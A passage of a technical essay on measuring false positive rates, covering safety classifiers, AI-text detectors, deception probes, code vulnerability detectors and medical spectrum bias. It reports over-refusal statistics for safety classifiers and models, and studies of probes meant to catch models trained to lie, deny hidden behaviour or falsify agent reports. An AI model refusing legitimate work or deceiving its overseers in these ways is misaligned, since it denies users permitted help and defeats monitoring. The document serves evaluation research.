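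That result rules out a badly broken detector, but it doesn't measure the FPR on the cited web pages, which may differ from RAID's texts in topic, style, length and date. The sample is also small. A detector with a true FPR of 1% would flag none of 200 texts about one time in seven.

### False refusals on production traffic

Developers of safety classifiers can sample live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers from Anthropic that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The version in the main test blocked material about chemical weapons. On 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

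This figure is the increase over the same chatbot without classifiers, so it leaves out harmless requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. The sample was unlabeled, so some of the 19 refusals may have been correct. Under different rules about what to block, the improved system had an FPR of about 1.74% on production traffic. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier prototype's refusal rates as impractically high.

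The same paper shows that a low average FPR can hide a high rate for particular users. The FPR was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a harder, graduate-level collection. Graduate-level chemistry questions are probably rare on Claude.ai. If they made up one conversation in 1,000, an FPR of 26% on them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate, but a chemistry student who asked them would be refused about a quarter of the time.

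*BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening biological designs, found large differences between models on a similarly specialised pool. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to process 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Haiku also refused none of the toxin sequences, while Sonnet refused 82.8% and Opus 76.4%, so Haiku's rate of zero on harmless sequences does not show good judgement about which sequences are safe.

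Figures for Claude Fable 5, a more recent Anthropic model, show the same gap between pools, though the evidence is weaker. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports Anthropic's statement that the model's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That share includes correct triggers. An informal online test, *fable5 classifier fpr*, reports that the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question and none in mathematics or philosophy. Both figures could be right, since academic biology is a small part of ordinary use. The test measured the classifier at one point in time, and Anthropic can adjust it without changing the model.

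Anthropic's documentation for recent models also shows why the pool matters. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate requests than Sonnet 4.6 on coding tests related to cybersecurity. In July, it placed Opus 5 among the recent models with the fewest false refusals on a set of harmless requests. In September, it wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic had accepted that some harmless requests would be blocked in exchange for a wider safety margin. Readers can't combine these comparisons into one ranking, because a model that does well on general requests may do badly on security work.

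### Detectors of AI-written text

The best-known case of an average hiding a badly affected group is in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the average false positive rate on the 91 TOEFL essays was 61.22%, that all seven detectors flagged 18 of them, and that at least one detector flagged 89.

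The two sets of essays also differed in their topics and in the ages of the writers, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the English caused the false alarms. Liang and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT change the wording of both sets. The detectors flagged many more of the American essays after it simplified their vocabulary. The average FPR on the TOEFL essays fell to 11.6% after it enriched their vocabulary, according to *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Simple wording makes a text more predictable, and the detectors of the time treated predictable text as a sign of machine writing.

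An average over a whole university could easily hide this. If 5% of students wrote like the TOEFL group and the detectors never flagged anyone else, the overall FPR would be about 3%.

Newer audits test different detectors, so the 61% figure is out of date. For clean items, many use text written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which almost certainly has a human author. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) used pre-ChatGPT essays from the same kind of applicants it studied, so the topic and style match. GPTZero and Pangram both had very low FPRs when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. GPTZero also has a "mixed" label and gives a confidence level for each verdict. Counting "mixed" as a flag and accepting lower confidence raised its FPR about tenfold on the same essays.

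When the human-written controls are old, a detector can use signs of a text's age as a shortcut. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent authors will have used AI, so these rates are not FPRs. The true FPR on recent human writing could be anywhere from zero to somewhat above those figures, and results on old abstracts can't show where in that range it falls.

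False alarms are more frequent on web pages, at least for some detectors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran an open version of Pangram and another detector, Binoculars-Falcon, on 1.77 million English pages collected between 2019 and 2021. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. The expected count is the number of pages multiplied by both FPRs, so the two FPRs multiply to about 0.3%, and at least one of them must be 5.5% or higher (the square root of 0.3%). Requiring both detectors to agree reduced the FPR to 0.3%, but it also misses any AI-written page that only one of them catches. There were no joint false alarms in subsamples scored by a newer version, Pangram 4.

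The language of the text can matter more than any of this. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested publicly downloadable detectors on Kazakh passages. One detector, TMR RoBERTa, flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages. Its AUROC was 0.292, so it tended to score human writing higher than machine writing. A school that relied on an FPR measured in English would not know about this problem.

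### Setting a threshold on clean items

Evaluators also use random controls to set the threshold of a detector that gives scores. They run the detector on clean items and place the threshold so that, say, 1% of their scores lie above it. The share of defective items that score above the same threshold is the "recall at 1% FPR", a common headline figure for detectors.

The method comes with a real guarantee. Suppose the evaluator has *n* clean items and sets the threshold at the *k*th highest score. If a new clean item comes from the same pool, each of the *n* + 1 possible positions in the ranking is equally likely for it (ignoring ties). The chance that it scores above the threshold is therefore

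*k* / (*n* + 1).

If the threshold is set at the tenth-highest score among 999 randomly drawn clean items, the chance that another clean item drawn the same way scores above it is exactly 1%. This holds for any detector, even a useless one, because it doesn't depend on what the scores mean. The 1% is an average over possible samples, so the false alarm rate for any one threshold may be somewhat higher or lower.

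*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* confirms that this works. It set the thresholds of several detectors to flag 1% of one set of human-written Kazakh passages, and the detectors then flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of other passages from the same pool. A trained detector left at its default threshold flagged 7.6% of the human passages and 10.3% of human text from the web.

The argument fails when the new items come from a different source, because their scores may be higher overall. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five methods of recognising harmful requests, four of which read a chatbot's internal signals. They set each method's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection. The table gives the range across four chatbots.

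| Method | Intended FPR | FPR on real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 5% | 11.6–27.2% |
| GradSafe | 5% | 7.8–30.4% |
| Linear probe | 5% | 12.4–19.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 2.6–9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 5% | 12.2–17.4% |

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of the results are higher than that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of method and chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues also set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat and got a lower FPR, so the pool, rather than the sample size, caused the high FPRs. With a larger ToxicChat sample, MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%.

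One reason for the failure is that MTK and the linear probe had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. They therefore scored new Dolly prompts as especially harmless, which lowered the threshold. An evaluator should set the threshold on a pool absent from the detector's training data, and ideally on more than one. Sharma and colleagues chose their classifiers' thresholds so that the FPR rose by at most 0.5 points on WildChat conversations with several turns, rose by at most 5 points on the contrast prompts of OR-Bench, and stayed below 5% on single WildChat questions.

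A published lie detector shows how fragile such a threshold is and what happens when the clean items change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, to detect deceptive answers. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with the threshold set to flag 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat instructions and answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a mistake in the code that set the threshold.

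The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores over each response. The code set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens across all the responses exceeded, when it should have used the average that only 1% of responses exceeded. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios dropped from 96% to 73.2%. The drop means that the correct threshold is higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the Alpaca responses.

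Cooney and colleagues then tested the corrected method on harder material. They trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One set, for example, assumes that the user is female but claims not to know the user's gender. The clean items are honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age or hair colour, so they are much closer to the lies than anything in Alpaca.

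The probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) was 0.85 on models that were only instructed to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. Recall minus FPR, the net score from the paired tests, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it was only 4 percentage points on the trained models. The FPR could have stayed at 1% with a recall of about 5%, or risen to 40% with a recall of 44%. An evaluator can tell these very different failures apart only by measuring the FPR again on the new honest answers.

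Part of the trouble was evidently that the threshold from Alpaca was in the wrong place. The probe's AUROC on the trained models was 0.75, which implies that some threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 or more. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that such probes also fire on fiction, role-play and some completely honest answers. The false alarm rate for users who ask for short stories may therefore be far higher than 1%.

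Recall can also depend heavily on the false alarm rate chosen. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many turns. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The paper measured false alarms per turn but recall per run. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a run, and the errors are independent, a 2% false alarm rate per turn would flag 33% of clean 20-turn runs.

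### Hard cases in a random sample

Hard cases are, on average, as rare in a random sample as in the pool it is drawn from. Suppose that one clean function in 1,000 closely resembles a vulnerable one, as function B resembles function A, and that a detector flags every such function. A random sample of 500 clean functions has a 61% chance of including none of these lookalikes. Even in a very large sample, these lookalikes would raise the FPR by only 0.1 percentage points.

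If the pool matches the code the detector will check, that small effect is correct, because users will rarely encounter these functions either. It is misleading if users encounter them more often than they appear in the pool. For instance, a security team that runs a detector mainly on recently patched code would see functions like B every day.

A low FPR may also show only that the controls were easy. If most vulnerable functions in a test are long and most clean ones are short, a detector that flags long functions can have a low FPR and high recall without recognising any defect. A crude classifier trained only on length, project and date can check for this problem. If it separates the two classes almost as well as the detector does, the test provides little evidence that the detector recognises defects.

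## Why the two designs give different specificity

The same detector can have a low FPR on random controls and a high one on near-identical distractors because, although both are clean, the distractors look more like defective items. The results so far only suggest this, since most come from different systems tested on different code. A small mathematical model shows how the gap arises, and a 2026 experiment measures it using the same pool of vulnerable functions for both designs.

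### Two detectors that random controls cannot tell apart

Suppose that a detector gives each item a score with three parts:

score = response to resemblance + response to the defect + noise.

The detector adds the first part for any item that looks like a defective one, such as a function that copies data into a fixed-size buffer. It adds the second part only if the item has the defect. The noise stands for everything else that affects the score, and it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags every item that scores above 1.5.

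Detector A adds 2 for resemblance and 0.5 for the defect. Detector B adds 0.5 for resemblance and 2 for the defect.

| Item | Mean score from A | Share that A flags | Mean score from B | Share that B flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective item | 2.5 | 84.1% | 2.5 | 84.1% |
| Near-identical distractor | 2.0 | 69.1% | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| Random control | 0 | 6.7% | 0 | 6.7% |

A defective item gets both parts, so its mean score from either detector is 2.5. The threshold of 1.5 is one standard deviation below that mean, so 84.1% of the normally distributed scores exceed it. A random control gets neither part, so its mean score is 0. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above that mean, and only 6.7% of the scores exceed it.

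A near-identical distractor gets only the first part. Detector A gives these distractors a mean score of 2, which is above the threshold, so it flags 69.1% of them. Detector B gives them a mean score of 0.5, one standard deviation below the threshold, so it flags 15.9%.

In general, if *a* is the response to resemblance, *b* the response to the defect, *t* the threshold, and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then

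- recall = Φ(*a* + *b* − *t*)
- FPR on near-identical distractors = Φ(*a* − *t*)
- FPR on random controls = Φ(−*t*).

A test with random controls measures the first and third of these rates. Both depend on *a* and *b* only through their sum, which is 2.5 for detectors A and B, so such a test can't distinguish them. A larger sample only makes the two estimates more precise. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the two detectors have the same recall and the same FPR at every threshold. Both have an AUROC of 0.96 on random controls, but on distractors it is 0.64 for A and 0.92 for B.

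The detector that flags every call to `memcpy` is an extreme version of A. It does not respond to the defect at all, so its FPR on distractors equals its recall, as GPT-OSS-20b's did on the FreeBSD function.

Using only distractors as controls can mislead in a different way. A detector C might give every item 1.5 points, plus 0.5 for resemblance and 0.5 for the defect. Its mean scores would be 2.5 on defective items and 2 on distractors, the same as detector A's, so a test on pairs couldn't distinguish C from A. But C's mean score on random controls would be 1.5, which is the threshold, and it would flag half of them. On ordinary clean code, it would raise more than seven times as many false alarms as A.

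An evaluator who has both kinds of clean item can run the formulas backwards. Let *z*(*s*) be the point below which a share *s* of a standard normal distribution lies, so that *z*(84.1%) = 1. Then

- *b* = *z*(recall) − *z*(FPR on distractors)
- *a* + *b* = *z*(recall) − *z*(FPR on random controls).

The results are only estimates because the model is simpler than real detectors. For example, ordinary functions resemble vulnerable ones to varying degrees, and the amount of noise may vary by kind of item.

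### Five models and one pool of vulnerable functions

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Semantic Trap*, tested both designs on the same detectors. Their framework, TrapEval, merges three collections of C and C++ functions, one of which is PrimeVul, and removes the duplicates. The merged collection has 24,758 vulnerable functions, 19,418 fixed versions and 392,313 other functions. From it they built two data sets:

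- V2P (vulnerable to patched) combines the vulnerable functions with their fixed versions.
- V2N (vulnerable to normal) combines the same vulnerable functions with 19,418 randomly chosen functions that have no vulnerable version in the same commit.

The patched functions are near-identical distractors. The unrelated functions are random controls, with the other functions in the merged collection as their pool.

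Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, training them further on nine tenths of each data set, and tested them on the remaining tenth. Each model learned to answer in one sentence that the code was vulnerable or safe. The models are small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and date from 2023 to 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's largest systems.

The first version of the paper gives these results, in per cent, for the models trained on V2N.

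| Model | Recall, V2N test | FPR on unrelated functions | Recall, V2P test | FPR on patched functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 20.6 | 95.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.5 | 21.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4 | 19.7 | 94.8 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 80.8 | 21.7 | 92.3 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 80.0 | 22.3 | 89.9 | 87.0 |

All five models flag about a fifth of the unrelated functions and about nine tenths of the patched ones. An evaluator who ran only the V2N test would report a specificity of around 80%, but the same models have a specificity of 6% to 13% on patched functions. In a revised version of the paper, the FPRs were similar, at 22% to 30% on unrelated functions and 94% to 95% on patched ones.

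Putting the numbers from the table into the formulas gives a combined response (*a* + *b*) of 1.6 to 1.8. The response to the defect accounts for only 0.15 to 0.34 of this total, or 9% to 20%. The share is 20% for detector A and 80% for detector B. Wrong labels probably make the estimate for the defect somewhat too low. If a function labelled vulnerable was actually harmless, its "fix" removed no defect, so no detector could use the defect to tell the two versions apart.

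One of the pairs comes from PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The function `pullf_read_max` reads data in several pieces and appends each piece to a temporary buffer. The loop should subtract the size of each piece from the amount still to be read, but it doesn't, so a later piece can run past the end of the buffer. The fix is one line, `len -= res;`. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B classified both versions as vulnerable. Huang and colleagues call this kind of failure a "semantic trap", in which a model learns what sort of code tends to be vulnerable rather than what makes a particular function vulnerable.

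The revised version also reports results for models trained to write out their reasoning along with the verdict. After this training on V2N, the FPR was 21% to 30% on unrelated functions and 40% to 65% on patched ones. The first range is almost the same as without reasoning, while the second is at least 29 percentage points lower. A test set containing only unrelated functions would therefore have shown almost no effect of reasoning on false alarms.

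It is less clear whether reasoning helped the models recognise defects. Huang and colleagues note that the reasoning models also had lower recall. In the two-part model, a weaker response to resemblance would lower both recall and the FPR on patched functions, but not the FPR on unrelated functions, even if the response to the defect stayed the same.

A separate language model sorted the errors in the written reasoning into eight categories. For Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on V2N and tested on V2P, it attributed 32% of false alarms and 6% of missed vulnerabilities to misreading the order or conditions in which the code runs. Misunderstanding how library functions behave accounted for another 18% of false alarms and 5% of misses. These errors fit a detector that flags a risky operation without following the check that makes it safe. But one language model made all the assignments, so the percentages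 are a rough guide at best.

### A probable overlap with the training data

Both test sets take their vulnerable functions from the same pool, so a model's recall should be about the same in each. In the table, however, Qwen2.5-Coder's recall is 84.5% in the V2N test and 97.1% in the V2P test. Each test set has roughly 2,500 vulnerable functions, so chance could explain a difference of one or two points, but not 13.

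The likely cause is that the models had seen many of the V2P test functions before. Huang and colleagues do not say whether they split the two data sets at the same commits. If the splits were independent, about 90% of the vulnerable functions in the V2P test set were also in the V2N training set, labeled "vulnerable".

Two other results in the paper support this explanation. Before fine-tuning, each model's recall on the two test sets differed by less than 2 points, so neither set is harder. After fine-tuning, all ten models (five trained on each data set) had higher recall on the other data set's test set than on their own. Models normally do worse on unfamiliar data unless it contains functions they have already seen.

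An overlap would also raise the FPR on patched functions. Each patched function is nearly a copy of a vulnerable one, so a model that has memorised the vulnerable version will tend to flag the patched version too. The 94% FPR is therefore probably too high for code the model has never seen.

An extreme assumption gives a lower limit on the FPR for patched functions without a twin in the training data. Suppose 90% of the patched functions had a twin and Qwen2.5-Coder flagged all of them. They would account for 90 points of its 94.1% FPR, leaving 4.1 points to come from the other 10%. The FPR on those functions would be 41%, still almost twice the rate on unrelated functions. For the models with lower FPRs, the same calculation gives a limit too low to be useful.

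A more realistic assumption is that a model usually gives a patched function the same verdict as its vulnerable twin, whether or not it has seen the twin. In the V2P test, Qwen2.5-Coder flagged patched functions 3 percentage points less often than vulnerable ones. Its recall on new functions was 84.5%, so if the same difference held for them, its FPR on their patched versions would be about 81%.

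Another experiment points to a similar figure. Huang and colleagues changed the test functions in seven ways that don't affect what the code does, such as renaming the function, adding comments, and inserting code that never runs. These changes should make memorised functions harder to recognise. For out-of-bounds writes, one of the most common types of flaw in the data, the models trained on V2N then flagged 67–79% of the patched functions, down from 86–96%. Their FPR on unrelated functions barely changed, from 21–27% to 20–26%.

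The overlap may therefore have added roughly 10 to 25 points to the FPR on patched functions, which is too little to explain the gap of about 70 points between the two designs. Evaluators who repeat the comparison can avoid the overlap by splitting the commits before building either data set.

### When distractors are the easier set

Near-identical distractors do not always produce more false alarms than random controls. The next table gives the FPRs (in per cent, from the first version of the paper) for the models before fine-tuning and after training on V2P.

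| Model | Untuned, patched | Untuned, unrelated | Trained on V2P, patched | Trained on V2P, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 13.0 | 63.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 64.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 18.2 | 60.5 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 51.9 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 60.1 | 75.0 |

The untuned models show no consistent pattern. Qwen3-8B and Llama flagged more of the patched functions, while DeepSeek LLM flagged more of the unrelated ones. The two coding models flagged almost no functions, and fewer than 2% of the vulnerable ones, so their low FPRs are uninformative. In the revised version, the gap for the untuned Qwen3-8B is only 5 points, so most of the large gap after training on V2N must come from the training.

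After training on V2P, all five models raised more false alarms on unrelated functions than on patched ones. For Qwen3-8B, the revised rates are 75% and 62%. The models' net scores on the V2P test were 6 to 13 points, so they could tell a vulnerable function from its patched version slightly better than chance. On the V2N test, where they had to tell vulnerable functions from unrelated ones, their net scores were between −4 and 1, which is about chance.

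One possible reason is that the V2P training data contain only vulnerable and repaired functions, with no ordinary ones. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that most repairs add code, so a model may learn to treat an added check as the sign of a safe function. It would then flag safe functions that lack such a check because they never needed one. V2P also has more vulnerable functions than safe ones (56% to 44%), which rewards a model for answering "vulnerable" in uncertain cases.

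Nobody has tested these explanations directly on TrapEval. But they fit the training experiments in *Cyber-JEV*, where adding unchanged functions lowered the FPR far more than adding fixed ones.

An evaluator can therefore treat the FPR on near-identical distractors as an upper limit on the FPR in use only for a detector like A or B, whose scores rise with resemblance. The models trained on V2P gave higher scores to code that looked nothing like a known vulnerability, so a test made up only of pairs would have missed the higher of their two FPRs.

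### How near is near-identical?

"Near-identical" pairs vary in similarity, because some fixes change one character and others rewrite half the function. Huang and colleagues measured the similarity within each pair with CodeBLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the wording, grammatical structure, and data flow of two pieces of code. For this test they split V2P again, this time keeping both members of each pair on the same side, and retrained the models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the net score in percentage points.

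| CodeBLEU | Functions | Recall | FPR | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 1,396 | 43.0% | 34.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 684 | 48.9% | 34.1% | 14.8 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 540 | 50.0% | 26.3% | 23.7 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 384 | 55.3% | 33.0% | 22.3 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 246 | 61.7% | 31.2% | 30.5 |

The net score is more than three times as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar. The other four models had net scores of 4 to 10 points for the most similar pairs and 16 to 30 for the least similar.

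Nearly all of the improvement comes from recall. When the patch was larger, the models caught a higher share of the vulnerable functions, perhaps because flaws that need a large repair are easier to see. Their FPR on the patched functions stayed close to a third throughout.

The revised version of the paper found a weaker relationship. The rank correlation between similarity and correct answers was statistically significant but smaller than 0.1 for all five models, and for the reasoning models it was no longer significant. Similarity probably affects the score, but only slightly for any single pair. Publishing the distribution of similarity within the pairs would still help readers compare paired benchmarks.

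The new data split changed the FPR far more than similarity did. Under the old split, Qwen3-8B flagged 63% of patched functions, with a recall of 73%. Under the new one, it flagged about a third, and its recall was mostly around 50% or lower. The new data set has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, which may have made the model less likely to answer "vulnerable". Its net score on the most similar pairs was 9.0 points, close to the 9.3 points it scored on the whole test set under the old split.

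### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the effect of easy and difficult controls since at least 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein reported that a test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients. This is usually called spectrum bias, because the patients in a study may cover only part of the spectrum that doctors see.

A common cause is the case-control design, in which researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately. The healthy group has neither the disease nor its symptoms, so even a test that responds only to symptoms will rarely flag anyone in it. In a clinic, people who turn out not to have the disease often have another illness with similar symptoms. They play the same role as near-identical distractors, although their illness resembles the disease much less closely than one version of a function resembles another.

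The patients in case-control studies can be unrepresentative too. Pavlou and colleagues describe them as "the sickest of the sick", and testing on such patients makes sensitivity look too high. The equivalent for code would be a benchmark whose vulnerabilities are all blatant and whose clean functions come from an unrelated source.

In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) show how much specificity can vary for one test, the smear test for cervical cancer. Their French study analysed 1,781 women who had both a smear and an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Of these, 1,320 had come for routine screening. The other 461 were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had been abnormal. Laboratory staff read each smear in the ordinary way, and two pathologists later read it again without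 knowing the woman's history.

| Reading | Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Screening | 70% | 94% | 6% |
| Ordinary | Referral clinic | 93% | 60% | 40% |
| Without the history | Screening | 75% | 92% | 8% |
| Without the history | Referral clinic | 89% | 77% | 23% |

In the ordinary reading, the test flagged 6% of the healthy women at screening and 40% of those at the referral clinic. An earlier smear had picked out the women at the clinic, so they were bound to include many whose healthy cells look abnormal. A similar selection would occur if a code reviewer checked only changes that another tool had flagged.

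The second reading reduced the gap in FPR from 34 points to 15. Elie and Coste attribute the setting's effect on the ordinary reading to the readers' knowledge of the women's history. The second reading also had two pathologists and a procedure for settling disagreements, which may have helped narrow the gap. A prompt that mentions the code came from a security fix could influence a language model in a similar way, so evaluators should give the model the same background information for both kinds of clean item.

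Infection with the human papillomavirus (HPV) had an even clearer effect. The virus changes how cells look, even in women who have no lesion. The smear test flagged 24% of the healthy women who tested positive for HPV and 7% of those who tested negative, and the second reading did not change these figures. HPV makes a clean item resemble a defective one, as the first part of the score does in the two-detector model.

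Sensitivity rose along with the FPR in both comparisons. Readers at the referral clinic caught more of the disease and raised more false alarms, as also happens when someone lowers a threshold. Elie and Coste therefore use the term "spectrum effect" whenever sensitivity or specificity differs between groups, and "spectrum bias" only when the likelihood ratio differs as well. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the FPR, and it determines how much a positive result should raise a doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient is ill. In the ordinary reading it was 12.3 at screening and 2.3 at the clinic, so a doctor who applied the screening figure at the clinic would put far too much trust in a positive smear.

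Two reviews of many tests, both cited by Pavlou and colleagues, suggest that the choice of controls matters on average, though less than in TrapEval. In Lijmer's 1999 review of 184 studies, case-control designs overestimated accuracy about threefold. In Rutjes's 2006 analysis of 31 meta-analyses, studies that had not enrolled every eligible patient in a given period overestimated accuracy by about 50%.

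These factors apply to the diagnostic odds ratio and not to the specificity, which could hardly triple. The diagnostic odds ratio is

[recall / (1 − recall)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)].

A test might have a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5% in a case-control study. If its odds ratio was three times too high, entirely because the controls were easy, its FPR among ordinary patients would be 13.6%. If the odds ratio was 50% too high for the same reason, the FPR would be 7.3%. Pavlou and colleagues quote these two overestimates as averages, without a margin of error, and each comes from comparing different studies, which may also differ in other ways.

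For the TrapEval models trained on V2N, the odds ratio was 8 to 11 times higher with unrelated functions than with patched ones. The comparison with medicine is only approximate, because a clinic sees a mixture of easy and difficult patients, whereas every clean function in V2P is the patched version of a vulnerable one.

Individual tests don't always follow the average. In one study, emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the legs of every eligible patient, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not enroll patients consecutively reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%, so the larger difference was in sensitivity. A group with symptoms is also not always harder to test accurately. For ruptured silicone breast implants, a meta-analysis found that magnetic resonance imaging was far more accurate in studies of women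 with symptoms than in studies of women without them.

A test that responds to the cause of a disease need not give many false alarms, even among patients with similar illnesses. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of an automated test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria. The patients had suspected tuberculosis of the spine, which doctors can easily confuse with other spinal infections and with cancer. The pooled specificity was still 100% (95% confidence interval 99% to 100%). Back pain or an abnormal scan does not affect a test for bacterial DNA, so the test behaves like detector B.

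That result relies on diagnoses that combined several kinds of evidence. In the studies that diagnosed tuberculosis by laboratory culture alone, the pooled specificity was 62%. Cultures often fail to grow when a sample contains few bacteria, so some of the patients counted as false positives probably had the disease.

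## Whether the items labelled clean are clean

Code benchmarks, like the tuberculosis cultures, can count defective items as clean. An FPR assumes that every item in the negative set is clean, but most data sets label a function clean only because nobody has recorded a vulnerability in it. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) audited only the "vulnerable" labels in its data sets, because there is no source of ground truth for the other labels.

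### Three ways a clean label fails

The fix may be incomplete. Function B, the repaired version of `set_name`, rejects any `len` equal to or greater than the size of the array. If the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, a `len` equal to the size would pass the check, and the line that adds the closing `'\0'` would write one byte past the end. A data set built from fixing commits would still label the function clean. This problem affects only near-identical distractors, since a random control has no fix.

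The item may also contain a different defect that nobody has reported. This can happen in either design, but it is probably more common in recently repaired functions, because code that had one vulnerability is more likely than average to have another. *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026) provides a rough measurement from VulSpot, a data set that includes 14,891 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions. A later entry in the public CVE register of vulnerabilities led to another patch for 9% of these fixed functions, and for 7% across all 21 languages in the data set.

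The 9% includes both incomplete fixes and separate defects. It excludes undiscovered defects, so the true share could be higher. However, about three quarters of the vulnerable functions in these pairs come from the Linux kernel, which has registered thousands of vulnerabilities a year since 2024. Other projects may be less likely to patch the same function twice.

Nobody has a comparable figure for random controls, and Ouchebara and Dupont describe the untouched functions in VulSpot as "only assumed safe". The mislabelled share is probably much lower for random controls. In the whole repositories described earlier, known vulnerabilities affected at most 0.18% of functions on average. Even if hidden vulnerabilities were ten times as common as known ones, fewer than 2% of the controls would be mislabelled.

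Finally, the test may leave out the context needed to tell whether an item is clean. Function B copies `len` bytes from `src`. If a caller passes a `len` greater than the length of `src`, the copy reads past the end of `src`, and the new check doesn't prevent this. Nobody can tell from the function alone whether such a caller exists, so a reviewer who flags B for this reason has not clearly made a mistake.

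Missing context can affect any test that shows isolated functions. It does the most damage to near-identical distractors, where the correct answer depends on one small difference, and the effect of that difference may depend on code elsewhere. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined functions labelled vulnerable in several data sets. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports that the 2024 paper's auditors confirmed 104 vulnerable functions in two of those data sets and judged that none of them could be identified as vulnerable from the function body alone.

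### What wrong labels do to the measured rate

Suppose that a share *q* of the items labelled clean is actually defective. A detector flags a share *f* of the truly clean items, which is its true FPR, and a share *r* of the hidden defects. The evaluator counts both kinds of flag as false alarms, so

observed FPR = (1 − *q*)*f* + *qr*.

With *f* = 5%, *q* = 10% and *r* = 60%, the clean items contribute 4.5 percentage points to the observed FPR and the items with hidden defects contribute 6. The observed FPR is therefore 10.5%, about twice the true rate, and more than half of the alarms counted as false are correct.

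A detector that is better at finding defects gets a larger penalty. The table compares four detectors on a negative set in which 10% of the items are mislabelled.

| Detector | True FPR | Share of hidden defects flagged | Observed FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |
| A worse one | 8% | 20% | 9.2% |
| A perfect one | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| One that flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

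The 8% detector appears to have the lower FPR, but it raises more false alarms and finds a third as many hidden defects. A perfect detector would score at least 10%.

Subtracting *f* from both sides of the formula gives

observed FPR − *f* = *q*(*r* − *f*).

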